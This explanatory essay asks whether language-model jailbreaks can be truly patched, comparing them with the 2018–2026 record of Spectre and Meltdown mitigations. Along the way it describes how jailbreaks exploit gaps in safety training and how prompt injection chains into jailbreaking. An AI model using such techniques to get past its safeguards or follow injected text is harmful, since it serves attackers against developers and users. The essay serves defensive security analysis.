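# Can jailbreaks be patched? Learned safety behavior compared with speculative-execution flaws in processors

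## What counts as patching a processor flaw or a jailbreak

Spectre is a class of security flaws in processors. Researchers made it public on January 3, 2018, together with a related flaw called Meltdown, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices. Chip makers and software developers have issued mitigations ever since, and researchers have kept finding ways around them. In August 2026, Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* reported a bypass of the latest mitigations on AMD and Intel processors.

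Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model help anyway. As with processor flaws, developers patch jailbreaks and people keep finding new ones. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on how each flaw works and on what counts as a patch.

### How a wrong guess leaks data

A processor runs much faster than the memory that supplies it. When a program reaches a branch, a point where the next instruction depends on some condition, the value that settles the condition may still be on its way from memory, and the wait can last several hundred clock cycles. In a modern processor, a component called the branch predictor guesses which way the program will go, largely from what happened at that branch before. The processor saves a checkpoint of its state and runs ahead along the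 guessed path while it waits, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess was right, the work is already done when the value arrives. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the checkpoint, having lost about as much time as it would have by waiting.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that wrong guesses affect security. Engineers had long assumed they did not, because the program never receives the discarded results. But going back to the checkpoint does not remove what the discarded instructions loaded into the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache takes less time than reading from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can work out what another program loaded. If the choice of what to load depended on a secret, the timing reveals the secret.

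Spectre variant 1 exploits branches that enforce a limit. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 entries and checks that a requested position is on the list before looking it up for a user. In ordinary execution, this check stops anyone from reading past the end. But if the branch predictor predicts from past requests that the check will pass, the processor may start looking up an out-of-range position before the check has finished, and so read whatever lies in memory beyond the list, perhaps a password. When the check fails, the processor discards the look-up, but a trace of it remains in the cache. The program has no bug in the usual sense, since the check is correct and in the right place. Variant 2 exploits a different prediction, about where a jump will land.

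Hiding the cache changes would not be enough, because the secret can also leak in other ways. Kocher and colleagues discussed some of these, such as measuring how long a multiplication unit stays busy, and concluded that almost any observable effect of speculative work could leak information.

Meltdown is similar, but it gets around a rule that the processor itself enforces, which bars ordinary programs from reading the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that the affected chips fetched the data and checked the permission in a kind of race, so later instructions could use the forbidden data before the refusal took effect. The processor then discarded those instructions, but again a trace stayed in the cache. In their tests, an ordinary program read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with about 0.02%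 of it wrong.

Meltdown does not involve branch prediction. Its discarded instructions use data that the program had no permission to read. In Spectre, they read only memory that the victim program may read at any time, but they do so in circumstances where the program's own logic would have prevented the read. Lipp and colleagues could not get Meltdown to leak kernel memory on AMD or ARM chips, while Kocher and colleagues got Spectre working on Intel processors, AMD's Ryzen, and ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

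### How a model comes to refuse, and where a developer can step in

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then trains it on much less material to follow instructions and behave safely. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of this safety training, in which the developer collects requests that violate its policy, pairs each with the response it wants, and trains the model on the pairs. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is likely to refuse such requests.

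This procedure does not install a check comparable to a processor's permission bit. The model learns a tendency from examples and generalizes it, more or less well, to requests it has not seen. Jailbreaks use inputs that fine-tuning has missed, and Williams-King and colleagues point out that the model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.

One of several ways a developer can respond to a reported jailbreak is to change the model's weights by training on that jailbreak and similar ones. This is slow, and it reaches only the copies that the developer runs. Anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can keep using the old version.

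The developer can also change the system instructions, the text it places before the user's message. That takes minutes, but the model receives both texts as one string, with no strict boundary between them. According to Williams-King and colleagues, a single short phrase overrode system instructions on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024.

Classifier safeguards are separate models or probes that screen the main model's inputs or outputs, and a developer can retrain them without changing the main model. Developers can also apply rules to accounts, such as request limits, abuse monitoring and suspensions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists refusal training, rate limits, output filtering and abuse monitoring among the defenses against an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies.

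"The developer fixed the jailbreak" can describe different events. Adding a classifier that catches the input changes the product without changing the model, so the same model may still comply with that input in a different product.

Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injection, although people often group them together. In a prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who hides text in an email or a web page. The model reads the text during a task and follows it as if it came from the user, who is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and gets the model to violate the developer's policy. The two can occur together. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on AI systems as a sequence in which the attacker gets in through prompt injection, then uses jailbreaking to get past safety training. It compares the jailbreaking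 step to an intruder on an ordinary user account gaining administrator rights. Other writers use "prompt injection" for both, so their claims about what can't be fixed may refer to either or both.

### Four outcomes of a patch

A patch for either kind of flaw can end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What has changed | What it would look like for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| One instance blocked | One working attack no longer works | The reported input fails, but a modest variation still succeeds |
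| Class made harder | Attacks with the same cause take more effort or succeed less often | Testers need more hours, or the attack success rate drops but stays above zero |
| Class removed by redesign | The cause is gone | No attack of that kind works, even for people who know the new design |
| Risk accepted | The flaw stays, and its owner limits the damage or lives with it | The developer leaves the input working and relies on monitoring or restricted access |

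Only a redesign that removes the cause is a fix in the strict sense. Blocking a single attack and making a class of attacks harder are mitigations. They can be very useful, but they leave the cause in place.

Placing a real patch in this table takes care, for two reasons. First, blocking one instance of an attack and removing its whole class look the same from outside until somebody tries a variation, so an announcement that an attack has stopped working is weak evidence of which one happened. The result of an adaptive attack, one designed with the new defense in mind, is stronger evidence. Second, classes have no natural boundaries. A class could be all jailbreaks that disguise a request in a particular way, or all inputs that get forbidden help from a given model, and a developer might remove the narrower class while barely reducing the wider one.

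### Meltdown and Spectre variant 1, sorted

Meltdown was first patched in software, using KAISER, an operating-system change that researchers had already designed for another purpose. Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space, though programs were not allowed to read it. KAISER unmaps almost all of it while an ordinary program runs, so the premature read has nothing to fetch. Lipp and colleagues tested KAISER and found no leak of kernel memory, apart from a few locations that must stay mapped because of how Intel-type processors are designed. Those locations hold no passwords, though they may hold addresses that would help with other attacks. *Fallout* (2019), a paper on a later processor attack, describes a consensus across academia and industry that KAISER protects against Meltdown if correctly implemented.

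In the table's terms, KAISER made the class much harder to exploit. It did not remove the cause, because the processor still checked permission too late. Removing the cause took new chips. Bekker (2018), in *Bekker's Blog*, reported that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced in March 2018 that the company had redesigned parts of its processors to protect against Variant 3 (Meltdown) and Variant 2 of Spectre. According to Ertl (2025), in *Fix Spectre in Hardware! Why and How*, manufacturers repaired the Meltdown flaw in hardware fairly quickly or, in AMD's case, never built it in.

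Meltdown is an example of a class of flaw removed by redesign, though when it was removed depends on how the class is defined. The original attack exploited the late check of the permission that separates kernel memory from user memory. According to *Fallout*, later attacks in the Meltdown family exploited late checks of other permissions, such as whether a program may write to a region of memory. The class can be called closed if it includes only programs that read kernel memory through the original late check, but it stayed open longer if it includes any discarded instructions that use data before some check has finished.

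In the same announcement, Krzanich said that Spectre variant 1, by contrast, would "continue to be addressed via software mitigations". AnandTech's *Intel at Hot Chips 2018* reports the same split for Intel's next server chips, with Meltdown addressed in hardware and Variant 1 left to the operating system.

The software fix is closer to blocking individual instances of the flaw. The Linux kernel documentation describes a helper function that keeps a limit check effective even while the processor is speculating. A programmer has to call it at each place where an attacker could abuse a check, so any place that nobody has noticed remains vulnerable.

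Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, can protect programs more broadly by inserting barriers that stop speculation or by blanking out sensitive values whenever the processor might be on a wrong path. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of speculative load hardening, the best-known blanking technique. Its first automatic version masked the addresses or values that a program loads from memory. Researchers then found that this left other leaks open, and extended the technique to every potential source of leaks. Applying the extended version throughout a program makes this class of flaw much harder to exploit but slows the program considerably, which is one reason developers do not switch it on everywhere.

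Manufacturers have not made the redesign. Ertl, who counted the attacks up to August 2023, found that even the latest speculating processors from every manufacturer were vulnerable to Spectre, and Davoli and colleagues still call variant 1 a critical concern in 2026. Vendors have in effect accepted the risk that remains after the software patches.

Manufacturers redesigned processors to fix Meltdown but not Variant 1, mostly, it seems, because the two flaws have different causes. Meltdown arose because processors checked permissions too late, and a manufacturer can move that check while keeping nearly all the speed of running instructions early. Variant 1 has no late permission check to move. The processor reads memory that the program may read, based on a guess that is usually right, and that guessing makes the processor fast. Kocher and colleagues thought that a sound solution would require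 new processor designs and a new understanding between hardware and software makers about what a processor may reveal. Until then, they wrote, people should regard any software or microcode countermeasure as a stop-gap.

### Earlier comparisons with computer security

People in AI safety have long borrowed from computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on the Arbital wiki, holds that the two fields share a way of thinking because both have to expect something intelligent to search for any flaw in a defense. But the entry's concern is AI systems smarter than their designers, not users with clever prompts.

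*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, published by the security writer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security in May 2024, addresses patching more directly, using the American telephone network of the 1960s as its main example. Callers could get a free call by whistling at the right pitch because the network sent its control signals down the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of that removed the class of vulnerability. Signaling System 7, a redesign that became the standard in the 1980s, removed it by giving control signals their own channel.

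Schneier argued that language models have the same defect, since instructions and data reach them mixed together. Developers can easily prevent an individual attack once they know of it, but the number of possible attacks is infinite and there is "no way to block them as a class". AT&T's solution is unavailable, at least for now, because the flaw is also the useful feature, as it is in Spectre variant 1. People want a model that changes its behavior in response to what it reads.

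Less of this carries over to jailbreaks than Schneier's wording suggests. He uses "prompt injection" broadly. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), which he wrote with Barath Raghavan, applies the term to coaxing a chatbot into forbidden answers. Putting instructions and data in separate channels would do little to prevent that, because users are entitled to give the model instructions, and even perfect separation would let their forbidden requests through. The model, or something around it, has to judge the content, so jailbreaks could remain even if somebody solves the problem of mixing instructions with data. The 2026 essay is also less certain than the 2024 one. It calls prompt injection unsolvable at one point, but later makes the more defensible statement that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel could be immune.

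In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs only with an initial, objected to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers who adopted parameterized queries eliminated SQL injection, because these queries guarantee that the database never treats the user's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that a similar cure for prompt injection may never arrive, because a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. The article therefore recommends making this class of attack less likely and less damaging, accepting that some risk will remain, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate that risk.

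Williams-King and colleagues treat safety training itself as a security problem. They draw six lessons from the history of cybersecurity, three of which bear on jailbreaks and related attacks. Prompt injection resembles memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites parts of a running program. Decades of defenses for C and C++ failed to end memory corruption, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most of it by design. The search for jailbreaks resembles the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that the defender has never seen. Safety training resembles the security of internet routing because engineers added both to existing systems. They describe current patches as bandaids for specific attacks and predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defenses.

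This position paper argues from analogy. Its evidence about models is mostly from 2022 to 2024, including a study of nine attacks and four defenses that found the defenses generally ineffective. One has to measure whether patches to later models cover only the reported attack.

Spectre is not among the six lessons. Ulaa's *Why prompt injection won't go away*, a post on a vendor's blog, does make the comparison, and quotes the reason Spectre's discoverers gave for the name: "it will haunt us for quite some time". But no scholarly work seems to have compared jailbreak patches with Spectre's patch record at any length. The closest is Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which is about prompt injection and mathematical proof.

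Dongol takes a definition of security from research on speculative execution. A program is relatively secure if everything it leaks under speculation would also leak if the processor ran each instruction strictly in order. Dongol applies this to an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, by comparing it with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never follows instructions from untrusted text. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the twin would not leak. Dongol then proves that a certain kind of fence achieves this. The software around the model withdraws every tool that an injection could use, at the latest when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The proof covers injections that trigger a single tool call and makes some assumptions about when the model follows them, but it does not require the model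 to resist any. Within those limits, the fence eliminates the whole class of attacks. However, an agent that loses its email tool in this way cannot answer the message it has just read.

Dongol notes that the analogy doesn't hold for where the barrier has to go. In a Spectre attack, the leaking code is already in the victim program, so a programmer can put a barrier just before it. In a prompt injection, the injected text supplies the leaking action, and the model may carry it out at any time after reading the text.

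Jailbreaks seem to share that problem. With Variant 1, defenders can at least search a finite program for vulnerable checks, however tedious the search. A chatbot user composes the attack from scratch in ordinary language, so defenders have no list of places to inspect. They also have no obvious tool to withdraw, because the forbidden thing is often the answer itself.

Which of the four outcomes a jailbreak patch achieves depends on whether it stops only the reported input or also others with the same cause, how much effort it adds for an attacker who knows about it, and whether it survives into the next version of the model. Jailbreaks are like Spectre if developers keep blocking individual jailbreaks and making attacks harder but never manage to remove the whole class because the weakness comes from the same flexibility that makes the models useful. They are more like Meltdown if somebody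 finds a specific flaw, equivalent to Meltdown's late permission check, that developers can fix by moving or replacing one part without giving up too much.

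## The record of speculative-execution patches, 2018 to 2026

Spectre variant 2 is the clearest example of vendors repeatedly patching a flaw whose cause remains. Defenses against variant 1 still protect one check or one program at a time, but chip makers and operating-system developers have introduced a series of general defenses against variant 2. Each relied on an assumption about what an attacker could do to the branch predictor, which researchers then tested.

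An ordinary jump instruction contains its destination. An indirect branch takes its destination from a register or from memory, so the processor often has to predict where it will land, using records of earlier branches. In 2018 the kernel and ordinary programs shared those records. An attacker could run a program that filled them with misleading entries, which engineers call training or poisoning the predictor, and then request a routine service from the kernel. When the kernel reached an indirect branch, the processor would briefly run ahead from an address the attacker had chosen.

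When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address on a short internal list called the return stack. It normally predicts where a return will land by reading the top entry, but attackers can poison this list too.

Developers have defended against variant 2 in two main ways. One is to rewrite indirect branches as returns and keep the return stack clean. The other is to have the processor keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of ordinary programs. *TONTOU*, an August 2026 MIT paper by Trujillo and Yan, recounts how both evolved and is the source for most of the steps below.

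| Approach | Defense | Assumption behind it | What overturned it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Retpoline (2018) | Processors do not predict returns the way they predict indirect branches | Retbleed (2022) | Intel: IBRS, later call-depth tracking. AMD: jmp2ret |
| Returns | jmp2ret (2022) | One cleaning on entry to the kernel is enough | Inception (2023) | Safe RET |
| Returns | Safe RET (2023) | Nothing can interfere between the cleaning and the return just after it | TONTOU (2026) | AMD: a kernel patch |
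| Isolation | eIBRS (about 2019) | Separating the predicted destinations is enough | Branch History Injection (2022) | Barriers for the branch history; Linux stops ordinary users loading eBPF programs |
| Isolation | No eBPF for ordinary users (2022) | The attack needs the attacker's own code inside the kernel | InSpectre Gadget (2024) | Clearing or isolating the branch history on entry to the kernel |
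| Isolation | Clearing or isolating the history (2024) | An outsider cannot get the kernel to poison its own predictions | Training Solo (2025) | Microcode, a new barrier instruction, changes to operating systems |
| Isolation | eIBRS, as patched by 2025 | The processor labels each prediction with the right privilege level | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Microcode |
| Isolation | Clearing or isolating the history, as of 2026 | Nothing can interfere after entry to the kernel | TONTOU (2026) | Intel: no new guidance |

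### From retpoline to TONTOU

Retpoline rewrites each indirect jump or call as a return. Just before the return runs, the code puts a harmless address on top of the return stack, so a wrong guess by the processor doesn't lead anywhere useful to an attacker. AMD at first recommended a simpler version for its chips, which put a barrier before each indirect branch to delay it. Researchers showed that the barrier was not enough, and AMD moved to the regular version.

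Engineers knew of a possible weakness in retpoline when they adopted it. If function calls are nested deeply enough, the return stack can run out of entries, and some processors then predict returns from the records they use for indirect branches. According to SecurityWeek, people considered the risk low, and retpoline became the main mitigation. In *RETBLEED* (2022), Wikner and Razavi exploited returns to leak kernel memory on fully patched Intel and AMD systems. The attack worked on Intel chips when the return stack ran empty, and on AMD chips because the predictor confused returns with other branches whose records were stored in the same place.

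Intel advised customers to use IBRS, a hardware restriction on indirect branch prediction, instead of retpoline. Windows already used IBRS by default, according to the news report *New Retbleed speculative execution CPU attack bypasses retpoline fixes*, while Linux needed updates. Linux later gained call-depth tracking, which refills the return stack when it is about to run out. AMD's mitigation, jmp2ret, sends every return in the kernel through one shared return instruction and cleans the predictor's record for that instruction each time a program enters the kernel.

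Cleaning on entry leaves a gap before the return runs, which an attack called Inception exploited in 2023. Inception built on Phantom, an earlier discovery that processors sometimes predict a branch where the code has none. It let an attacker put false entries on the return stack after the cleaning, while the kernel was running. AMD replaced jmp2ret with Safe RET, which puts a harmless entry on the stack immediately before every return.

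Safe RET shortened the vulnerable period to two instructions, and Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to hit that gap. A computer constantly pauses its work to handle interrupts from timers, network traffic and hardware, and ordinary programs can set timers. If an interrupt arrives between the cleaning and the return, the processor runs the interrupt's code first, and the return stack can be dirty again by the time the return runs. Developers had generally treated interrupts as harmless because they run the kernel's own code. The attack on AMD chips combines this technique with Inception, the attack AMD had built Safe RET to stop.

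Trujillo and Yan tested AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 4 processors and Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake, with Linux's default mitigations on. Using test code they had added to the kernel, they caused wrong predictions in 0.75% of attempts on Zen 2, 0.22% on Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Cascade Lake. They caused none on Zen 4, where Inception only partly corrupts the return stack.

The researchers built a complete attack only for Zen 2. It read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, which averaged 18 minutes each, it located the file holding the administrator's password hash. A low success rate per attempt matters little here because a program can try many thousands of times.

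The vendors responded differently. AMD told the researchers it planned a kernel patch, and MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses in your computer's processor* reported in August that AMD had released one. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) covers processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET, a technique AMD itself had recommended.

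Intel's security notice, *TONTOU* (2026), relates the behavior to attack scenarios that Intel's existing guidance addresses, and adds no new guidance. Intel says it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default mitigations do not prevent the technique. Arm, which also uses defenses of this kind, told them that the attack as described falls under "passive leakage", which Arm does not actively protect against.

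Intel has a point, because the results on its chips came from test code with an artificially long gap between cleaning and use. A real attack would also have to find suitable code already in the kernel, but the researchers consider that realistic because earlier attacks on Intel chips found such code in Linux. Of the four outcomes set out earlier, AMD again made this class of flaw harder to exploit, while Intel accepted the risk.

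One possible fix is to clear the predictor again whenever an interrupt ends. This looks workable on AMD chips. On older Intel chips it could help the attacker, because the attack there needs the predictor to be in the same state twice, and clearing it both times would make that more likely. Newer Intel chips have a barrier instruction that should work, judging by its description. Blocking interrupts while the kernel runs is another option, but it would make the whole system less responsive.

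Trujillo and Yan argue that any defense of this type must leave some gap, because cleaning the predictor and using it are separate events. They class Inception as an earlier attack on the same gap, from when the gap was much longer. AMD's successive defenses (jmp2ret, Safe RET and the 2026 patch) have therefore narrowed the gap, but it will remain as long as the processor predicts returns.

### From eIBRS to Branch Privilege Injection

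Retpoline was slow, and chip makers wanted a defense in hardware. Intel introduced enhanced IBRS, or eIBRS, in processors around 2019. It automatically keeps the destinations predicted for the kernel separate from those that ordinary programs have trained. Arm built a similar feature called CSV2.

Processors also keep a history of recently taken branches and use it to choose among stored destinations. In *Branch History Injection* (2022), Barberis, Frigo and colleagues found that Intel and Arm had isolated the destinations but not the history. An ordinary program could manipulate the history so that the processor chose the wrong one of the kernel's own destinations. Their exploit leaked kernel memory on Intel systems at 160 bytes per second.

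In 2022, the researchers who had broken the isolation defenses also analyzed a hypothetical defense that would isolate the history as well. They concluded that practical attacks would remain unless the predictor could never confuse two branches, so retpoline seemed to them the only practical defense for the foreseeable future. Retbleed broke retpoline that same year, and Intel advised users who relied on it to switch to IBRS, an isolation defense.

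After the Branch History Injection attack, Linux stopped letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel. People thought the attack was infeasible without these programs, but InSpectre Gadget showed in 2024 that it also worked with code already in the kernel. Intel then recommended clearing the branch history on every kernel entry for older chips and switching on a hardware feature called BHI_DIS_S for newer ones. Its latest chips have an automatic version of this feature, BHI_NO.

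This was close to the hypothetical defense that Barberis and colleagues had analyzed. In 2025 Wiebing and Giuffrida, in *Training Solo*, tested whether isolation could work in principle. Assuming that every isolation feature was free of mistakes, they showed that an ordinary user could still get the kernel to train its own predictor. Isolation does not prevent this, because the misleading records come from the kernel's own branches.

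The two complete exploits relied on simple filters that programs such as Docker and Chrome install in the Linux kernel. One leaked 1.7 kilobytes per second on Lunar Lake, then Intel's newest generation, and the other leaked 17 kilobytes per second on tenth- and eleventh-generation Intel chips. Vendors responded with microcode updates (changes to the low-level instructions inside the processor), new instructions, and changes to operating systems and hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Intel also recommended clearing the branch history after a filter runs.

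Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, showed that a prediction trained by an ordinary program can be labeled as the kernel's. The processor marks each prediction with a privilege level, such as user or kernel, and isolation depends on these labels. But the predictor updates its records with a delay, and if the processor switches to the kernel in the meantime, the prediction can get the kernel's label. The exploit worked on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors and leaked data at up to 5.6 kibibytes per second on one of them. Intel announced a microcode update in response (Intel, *Branch Privilege Injection*, 2025).

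In September 2026, VUSec, the group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam behind several of these attacks, published *Branch Target Reuse*. The paper examines just-in-time compilers, which write machine code while a program is running. These compilers often delete old code and put new code in the same memory. Processors make sure that the new code is what finally runs, but they do not always discard predictions about the old code. The processor can then speculatively execute from the middle of the new code, skipping the protections at its start.

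The group's exploit against the Linux kernel leaked 8 bytes per second on modern Intel chips despite all enabled mitigations. For SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in Firefox, the researchers had a proof of concept but no complete exploit. Oracle's GraalVM wiped out the stale predictions through its own activity before the researchers could use them, though they do not consider that a fundamental obstacle. Hardware vendors replied that processors already offer suitable barriers and that software should use them. Linux and Oracle have since deployed mitigations. The Linux patch flushes the predictions on all cores when a new filter reuses memory that held an old one, and discourages such reuse.

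### Processors that nobody had attacked

RISC-V is an instruction set that any company can use to design processors. Until August 2026, nobody had demonstrated a complete Spectre attack on a commercial RISC-V chip, and many people thought the chips were too simple to be vulnerable. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) assessed the three commercially available models that execute instructions out of order (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920) and found them all vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks.

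SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) lists Spectre variants 1 and 2, attacks on the return stack, and attacks on the processor's guesses about whether a read depends on an earlier write. On the C910, the researchers read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second.

*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* found that after eight years of patches for other chips, RISC-V still largely lacked mitigations in compilers, operating systems and applications. The instruction set has no dedicated instruction to stop speculation, so the researchers measured which existing instructions do so in practice and proposed those as a stopgap. They also searched the Linux kernel for vulnerable code and submitted patches, several of which the kernel's developers accepted.

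Companies with no part in Intel's or AMD's designs also built speculating processors that were vulnerable to Spectre, which suggests that the weakness comes from speculation itself. RISC-V chips had looked safe because researchers had mostly studied academic designs instead of the ones on sale, so a lack of known flaws is weaker evidence of safety than it might appear.

### Patches that were themselves faulty

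Some defenses were sound in principle but failed because the processor did not do what the patch required. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on formally verified protection, lists implementation mistakes as a common cause of failure, along with poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel, despite years of work by many developers.

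The indirect branch prediction barrier, or IBPB, is a command that is meant to erase all indirect branch predictions, so that one program cannot influence the next. Wikner (2024) reported in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that a microcode bug let some return predictions survive the barrier on two recent Intel core designs. Intel had corrected the bug in an update earlier that year. On some AMD systems, a different problem with the barrier exposed kernel memory if the machine ran the barrier at every entry to the kernel. Administrators could choose that setting as a more thorough alternative to Safe RET and similar patches.

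While working on Training Solo, Wiebing and Giuffrida found two more hardware flaws on Intel chips that defeated the same barrier. Intel named the more serious one Indirect Target Selection. The researchers' tests suggested that eIBRS still protected against it. After they reported it, Intel found that on some designs the flaw also broke the isolation between a virtual machine and its host. The researchers then confirmed this by reading a hypervisor's memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second on a tenth-generation chip.

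Two chips with nominally the same defense can also behave differently. According to Intel, BHI_NO means that BHI_DIS_S is always on. But Wiebing and Giuffrida found that the older BHI_DIS_S made the kernel's predictions ignore branch history entirely, while the newer BHI_NO still allowed predictions based on it. Trujillo and Yan found a similar difference when they tested interrupts with BHI_DIS_S enabled. They got wrong predictions on Arrow Lake but not on the older Raptor Lake, and they suspect that Arrow Lake's BHI_DIS_S is actually the newer version of the defense.

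*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) argues that such faults get through because of the way people test patches. Testers usually either confirm that the published attack no longer works or reason about the design on paper, which is laborious and error-prone. This has led to several incomplete or completely ineffective patches, and researchers routinely disprove vendors' claims about this kind of security.

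One testing tool runs large numbers of partly random programs on a real chip, records what leaks, and compares the results with a model of known leaks. Any leak outside the model is a possible new flaw. In 88 machine-days of testing on three Intel and three AMD processors, the tool found four new leaks and raised only two false alarms. Because it does not need to start from a known attack, it can find a related flaw that a test of the published exploit would miss.

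AMD assigned four vulnerability numbers after Oleksenko and colleagues reported their findings. Two of those flaws were in the news again in November 2026. They belong to a group of speculative-execution leaks called Transient Scheduler Attacks, which are not forms of Spectre variant 2. AMD disclosed them in earlier server processors in July 2025 and said its Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable.

The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD has corrected that statement. Both flaws affect Turin, its Zen 5 server line, in a somewhat different form. A third, newly discovered flaw also affects Turin. Google had already protected its cloud customers from one another. To protect programs inside a single virtual machine, customers had to install an operating-system patch and then fully stop and restart the machine, not just reboot it. Anyone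 who owned Turin servers had to update both the firmware and the operating system.

For the comparison with jailbreaks, it matters whether a patch fails because of a mistake or a wrong assumption. A vendor can correct a mistake in microcode and keep the design, as Intel did with the barrier. The problems described in Training Solo and TONTOU are harder to dismiss as mistakes. Training Solo's main argument holds even if vendors make none, and TONTOU's concerns a gap in every defense of the type it examines.

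### Meltdown, the flaw that chip makers removed

Meltdown's history was different. Its first software patch, KAISER, entered Linux as kernel page-table isolation. According to Oleksenko and colleagues, Intel and AMD have since addressed Meltdown in hardware, along with Foreshadow, a related attack from 2018, and microarchitectural data sampling, a group of leaks from the processor's internal buffers that includes the Fallout attack. None of the attacks in the table above makes the original Meltdown work again on a redesigned chip.

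Older chips still have the flaw. The same tool detected Meltdown during the tests on six processors, presumably on a model that predates the redesign, and owners of such machines still depend on the software patch. Foreshadow and data sampling needed their own patches, so chip makers closed the Meltdown family one leak at a time rather than with a single redesign.

Still, each repair lasted, unlike the variant 2 defenses, probably because designers had a late permission check to fix. That also sets Meltdown apart from variant 1. With variant 2, designers have to keep an attacker from influencing the processor's guesses at all.

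AMD has closed one part of variant 2 by giving up some speculation. Wiebing and Giuffrida found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips do not speculatively execute past indirect branches in the kernel at all. The processor may fetch the predicted instructions, but it does not run them. Like most people, they had expected AMD's Automatic IBRS to work like Intel's eIBRS. Because of this finding, they left AMD's chips out of the rest of their study. Trujillo and Yan tested only returns on AMD.

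AMD therefore seems to have removed the cause for indirect jumps and calls inside the kernel on those chips, but it gave up the speed that prediction would have provided. Zen 4 still relies on Safe RET to protect kernel returns. Intel offers a setting that turns off indirect branch prediction, but doesn't enable that setting by default. A vendor can evidently remove a narrow class of Spectre attacks when it is willing to stop predicting in a particular place.

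### Whether attacks have become harder

The published leak rates for attacks on patched systems do not show the steady decline one might expect if patches were gradually weakening this class of attack.

| Attack | Year | Processor | Leak rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Intel | 160 bytes/s | Barberis and colleagues |
| Training Solo, using branch history | 2025 | Intel Lunar Lake | 1.7 KB/s | Wiebing and Giuffrida |
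| Training Solo, using Indirect Target Selection | 2025 | Intel 10th and 11th generation | 17 KB/s | Wiebing and Giuffrida |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB/s | Rüegge and colleagues |
| TONTOU | 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | Trujillo and Yan |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | Recent Intel | 8 bytes/s | VUSec |

Leak rates rose about a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025, then fell to a few bytes per second in 2026. An attacker needs about a minute to read a megabyte at 17 kilobytes per second, and a little over two days at 5.47 bytes per second. All six attacks were far slower than Meltdown. But six results on different chips are too few to establish a trend, and researchers publish an exploit once it works, even if it could be made faster.

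Even a slow leak can expose passwords, their hashes and cryptographic keys, because they are short. The VUSec exploit followed the kernel's data structures to the administrator's password hash, so it had to read very little memory to find it.

The 2026 attacks are narrower in other respects. TONTOU's full exploit ran on one older AMD design, used all eight of its cores, and relied on a second attack for some of its steps. Branch Target Reuse needs a just-in-time compiler that reuses memory in a way that suits the attack. But Branch Privilege Injection let an ordinary program insert predictions of its choice labeled as the kernel's, which is more or less what variant 2 allowed in 2018, and it did so on six generations of processors with all patches installed. An attacker still needs to run code on the victim's machine, but still needs no special privileges there.

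Some services, such as Cloudflare Workers, run untrusted code from many customers side by side. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that no complete defense against Spectre was known and said the company aimed to make attacks impractical. Cloudflare developed a system that detects suspicious programs and moves them into separate processes.

Researchers working with Cloudflare later found a limitation in that system. In tests on the live service, they leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy. Cloudflare published the result in August 2026, after improving the detection and adding further layers of isolation.

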